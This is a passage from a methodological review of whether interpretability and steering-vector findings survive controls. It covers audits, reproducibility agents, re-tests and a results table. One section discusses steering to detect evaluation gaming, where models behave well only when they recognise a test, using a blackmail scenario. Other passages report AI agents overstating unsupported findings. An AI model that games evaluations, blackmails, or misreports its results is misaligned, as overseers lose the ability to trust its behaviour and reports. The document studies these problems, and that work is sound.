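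Joshi and colleagues warn that nobody should cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They are right, because a paper's wording is separate from its controls. The claim "patching these heads changed the answer" has no gap even if the researcher ran no controls, while "these heads perform the task" has one even if the heads beat 1,000 random sets. One of the five papers they used to calibrate the annotators overstated its result by this measure, although several groups had replicated the findings.

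The other audit, *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), examined ten well-known papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect would justify a causal claim. For patching, one such condition is that the patch does not activate a pathway the model never normally uses. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLPs failed this condition. None of the ten papers had a section that set out its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight, the researchers relied at least partly on a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, without separately explaining why that score would support a causal claim.

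Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. A paper can also test its assumptions without having such a section. Makelov and colleagues tested an assumption directly by replacing a layer's weights with random ones, yet the audit credits them with only a partial test.

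Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, and again no paper was coded as having the section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could not tell whether the main text had such a section, and the larger sample adds almost nothing. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed. They judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu say that the audit illustrates a problem and does not estimate how common it is.

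### Running the code again

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Ten were published projects by human researchers. AI agents had produced the other 20, which were ten replications of known results and ten answers to open questions.

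More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, but this is less bad than it sounds. The checks include whether any code is redundant, many failures came from missing packages or mismatched software, and an item passed only if the agent passed it in all three of its runs. Even a project with an 80% chance of passing each of seven independent checks would fail at least one 79% of the time.

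One checklist item, whether the key results have error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, comes close to the missing survey. Six of the ten human projects passed it. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the sample is small and was not drawn at random.

Other failures were more serious. One human project reported testing its method against attacks, but the code for those tests was missing. In an AI-generated study of how a model recognises unanswerable questions, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, but the agent that wrote the study still presented the circuit as important. Another agent tried to replicate Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the original logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent concluded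 that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The agent's failure is not evidence against the original circuit.

Human judges found 87 issues in the 30 projects. The checking agent found 67 of those, plus 51 that the judges had missed. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, and only one judge reviewed each project.

AI systems can also carry out replications. *Mechanist* (2026) introduces a system that reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers, and human judges scored its execution of the experiments at 92%. That score doesn't measure how many of the 16 papers' results held up.

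### Re-testing particular results

Re-tests of individual methods address the question more directly, and for steering the results have often been discouraging. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post that reviews work from two research groups, concludes that many steering methods are unreliable under more thorough evaluation and often fail outside their original set-up. Joshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tan and colleagues as an example of a direction that a probe reads accurately but that does not reliably change behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that separates examples of a concept very well can even push the model towards the opposite behaviour.

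Braun describes steering as effective on average but unreliable for many behaviours, and both can be true. Suppose a vector raises the target score by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%. The average gain is 0.15, and a test on held-out prompts will confirm it. That test supports a claim about the average effect, but not a claim about what steering will do to the next prompt.

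Published steering vectors have usually outperformed random directions easily. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), vectors built from training data reached success rates of up to 95%, while a random direction never exceeded 1%. But the outcome depends on the steering method. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely worked with ordinary steering, which uses one fixed strength, but could steer the model effectively when the strength was adjusted to the context. Steering a single neuron in each block of the network was also effective with adjusted strengths.

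This resembles the flexible searches that found an algorithm in untrained networks. When a procedure learns how strongly to steer in each context, the learned strengths can produce much of the effect that researchers would otherwise credit to the direction. The method is just as useful, but a random direction has to go through the same tuning as the real one, and good steering is weaker evidence that the model represents the concept along that direction.

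Jung and colleagues' story-writing experiment shows that whether a steering effect passes a significance test can depend on the correction and the baseline. They steered in both directions at six strengths, for 2,400 stories in total. At one of the weaker strengths, the 95% intervals for the difference from no steering excluded zero in both directions. After Holm's correction, both p-values were 0.0549, so neither effect met the criterion. At the next strength tested, steering met the criterion in only one direction when compared with no steering, but in both when compared with the random vector. Jung and colleagues consider effects in both directions relative to no steering to be supported only at the two highest strengths.

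Using more random vectors would not have exposed every weakness. Gao and colleagues repeated one of their analyses with five sets of random control vectors. With the original answer options, the standardised effect averaged 4.94 and stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 across the sets. When they reversed the options, the average effect fell to 0.00.

Some well-designed controls have supported the original claim. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly harmful, which is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether a steering vector derived from such training has the same effect in Qwen3.5-27B. The insecure-code vector produced misalignment scores of 23.3% and 35.3% on two benchmarks of harmful requests. A vector built in the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and all but one of the 613 answers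 given with this vector were coherent.

This control is much better than a random direction because it keeps the training procedure and the programming subject matter and changes only whether the code is secure. However, the researchers did not rescale the control vector to a standard length, so it may have disturbed the model less than the insecure-code vector did. Matching the two vectors by off-target KL would rule out this difference in dose.

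Researchers can also add the same vector at a different token position as a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies where a model stores its confidence in an answer before stating it. The researchers built their vectors from separate questions and added them at the tokens where they expected confidence to matter, and also at control positions, including one immediately after a suspected token. If the vector works equally well at both, the experiment has not shown where confidence is stored. A random direction cannot test this, because the claim is about position.

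A re-test can also end without a clear verdict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly correct and traced the conflict to differences in method that made the two studies incomparable. It would be inaccurate to count either one as simply a success or a failure.

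### Steering in developers' safety tests

AI developers now use steering to check whether their models behave well only because they recognise a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic steered the model with directions from sparse autoencoders and with vectors built from contrasting statements, such as "this scenario is fictional" and "this scenario is real". This reduced how often the model mentioned that it was being tested.

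If a model behaves worse when steered to suppress evaluation awareness, it may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test. But the steering might also have changed its behaviour directly, without changing its beliefs about being tested. A safety test therefore needs controls for specificity as much as a scientific claim does. Without them, people could attribute harmful behaviour to evaluation awareness when the steering caused it, or trust a model because one vector happened to make it cautious.

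A team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such controls on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where an AI agent could blackmail someone. Smith describes the team's findings in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. Besides vectors that contrasted tests with real use, the team built control vectors from sentences unrelated to either. One pair of sentences differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the bottom or top shelf.

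The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically blackmailed when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it never did, and it often remarked that it was in a test. Because reversing the vector reversed the effect, damage to the model cannot explain it.

A likely reason is that a vector built from a single pair of sentences keeps every incidental difference between them, while averaging over many pairs would shrink those differences. Some of them may point in a direction that affects how the model represents its situation.

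Smith concludes that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they are not neutral. This misunderstands the purpose of a null control, since a control that never has any effect can't distinguish a specific effect from one that many vectors would have. It would be more sensible to build many unrelated vectors and test whether the evaluation vector's effect is unusually large among them. If just one of 19 unrelated vectors has an effect at least as large, the p-value is 0.10. Smith reports neither the number of control vectors nor the blackmail rates, so we cannot calculate the p-value for this experiment. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real evaluation gaming, but it wants more work before anyone relies on them.

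Another approach is to train a model whose correct response to steering is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) during evaluation but not in deployment. A vector that removes evaluation awareness should therefore make the hints disappear during evaluation, and the paper's vector made the model act as if it were deployed. Null vectors are still needed alongside this positive control, because other disturbances might also make a model leave out type hints.

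*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a forum post, measures how well a direction separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The AUC was about 0.99 on new questions with the same framings as the training data, but about 0.81 on new framings with matched formats. Null comparisons, including random directions, prompt length and formatting alone, reached about 0.64. Without the test on new framings, the direction's moderate detection performance would have looked near-perfect.

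Informal replication sometimes happens quickly. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering a model towards expecting a machine to grade it made the model less agreeable and more Machiavellian. A commenter on the post reproduced the result with code written by Claude. The commenter also ran a useful check by removing what the directions for the grader and for the grading criterion had in common, to see what each contributed separately. However, the commenter had only briefly reviewed the code.

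Anthropic's own published research includes random-vector controls, such as the 100 trials in Lindsey's introspection experiments.

### Outcomes by control

The table collects the clearest results for each control, including those from earlier sections.

| Control | Results that held up | Results that weakened or failed |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Raj: the average steering gain was 0.125 when choosing settings and 0.124 on new questions | Raj: only 9 of 24 settings still changed behaviour and stayed within a 1-point limit on lost ability |
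| New templates, topics or framings | *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*: both size limits met in all 8 templates | Rai and colleagues: circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants |
| Isotropic directions | Raj: 105 of 109 settings at equal length, 92 of 109 at equal off-target KL | The remaining 4 and 17 settings |
| Shuffled labels | Raj: 79 of 109 settings | Luo and colleagues: the sycophancy vector narrowly failed a strict test |
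| Reassigned answer letters | Gao and colleagues: meaning outweighed letters on Social Chemistry 101 | The same study: letters outweighed meaning on NormBank in three of four models |
| Vectors built the same way for something else | *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*: secure code had no harmful effect | The AISI team, according to Smith: a bookshelf vector matched an evaluation vector |
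| Random heads from the same layers | Kadir and Sonntag: 2 of 12 sets of heads passed for necessity after correction | The same study: none of the 12 passed for steering |
| Random weights | Coordinates of places in Pythia-160M | Sentiment in BERT, and the direction found in a GPT-2 MLP |

The columns should not be added up, because some entries count vectors and others count circuits or datasets. Raj's 109 settings came from only 28 combinations of model and behaviour, and the twelve sets of heads came from one model. Narrowly missing a threshold of 0.01 is also different from an effect vanishing, and ten of the twelve sets of heads could not have passed the necessity test because they had too few random draws.

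The rows also test different claims, so a result can appear in both columns without contradiction. For example, in three of four models, Gao and colleagues' NormBank vectors changed the answer but failed when tested as vectors for a social norm.

### Which results get re-tested

Researchers rarely choose at random which results to re-test. Critics tend to pick results that look doubtful or whose failure would be striking, and a failure is easier to publish than a confirmation. Researchers who propose a method have the opposite incentive, since a control that undermines it may keep their paper from being published.

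Selective publication could make the same field look mostly unreliable in critics' papers and mostly sound in papers by researchers who test their own methods. Suppose 70% of published results would survive a suitable control. If critics are three times as likely to publish a re-test that fails as one that succeeds, only 44% of their published re-tests will be successes. If researchers who test their own methods are three times as likely to publish a success, 88% of their published re-tests will be successes.

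The choice of model adds another bias. Most of the re-tests used open models because researchers need access to the weights. Outsiders cannot repeat steering experiments on Claude, for example, without Anthropic's cooperation. Most of the models were also small by current standards, from GPT-2 small to about 14 billion parameters, because running many controls on small models takes less compute. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B are exceptions. Larger models may have cleaner representations of some concepts, or more backup components that hide a contribution, so survival rates could rise or fall with size.

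A random sample of 100 papers would be enough to estimate the survival rate with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Bai and colleagues report that their judges often needed more than 3.35 hours to check a human-written project, so checking 100 would take at least 335 hours, and adding new controls would take longer. Their agent took about an hour per project.

The researchers would have to fix the sample and the controls for each claim before seeing any results. They would also have to keep papers with missing or broken code in the sample and report them separately. If they dropped these papers, the survival rate would cover only papers with working code, whose results may well be more reliable.
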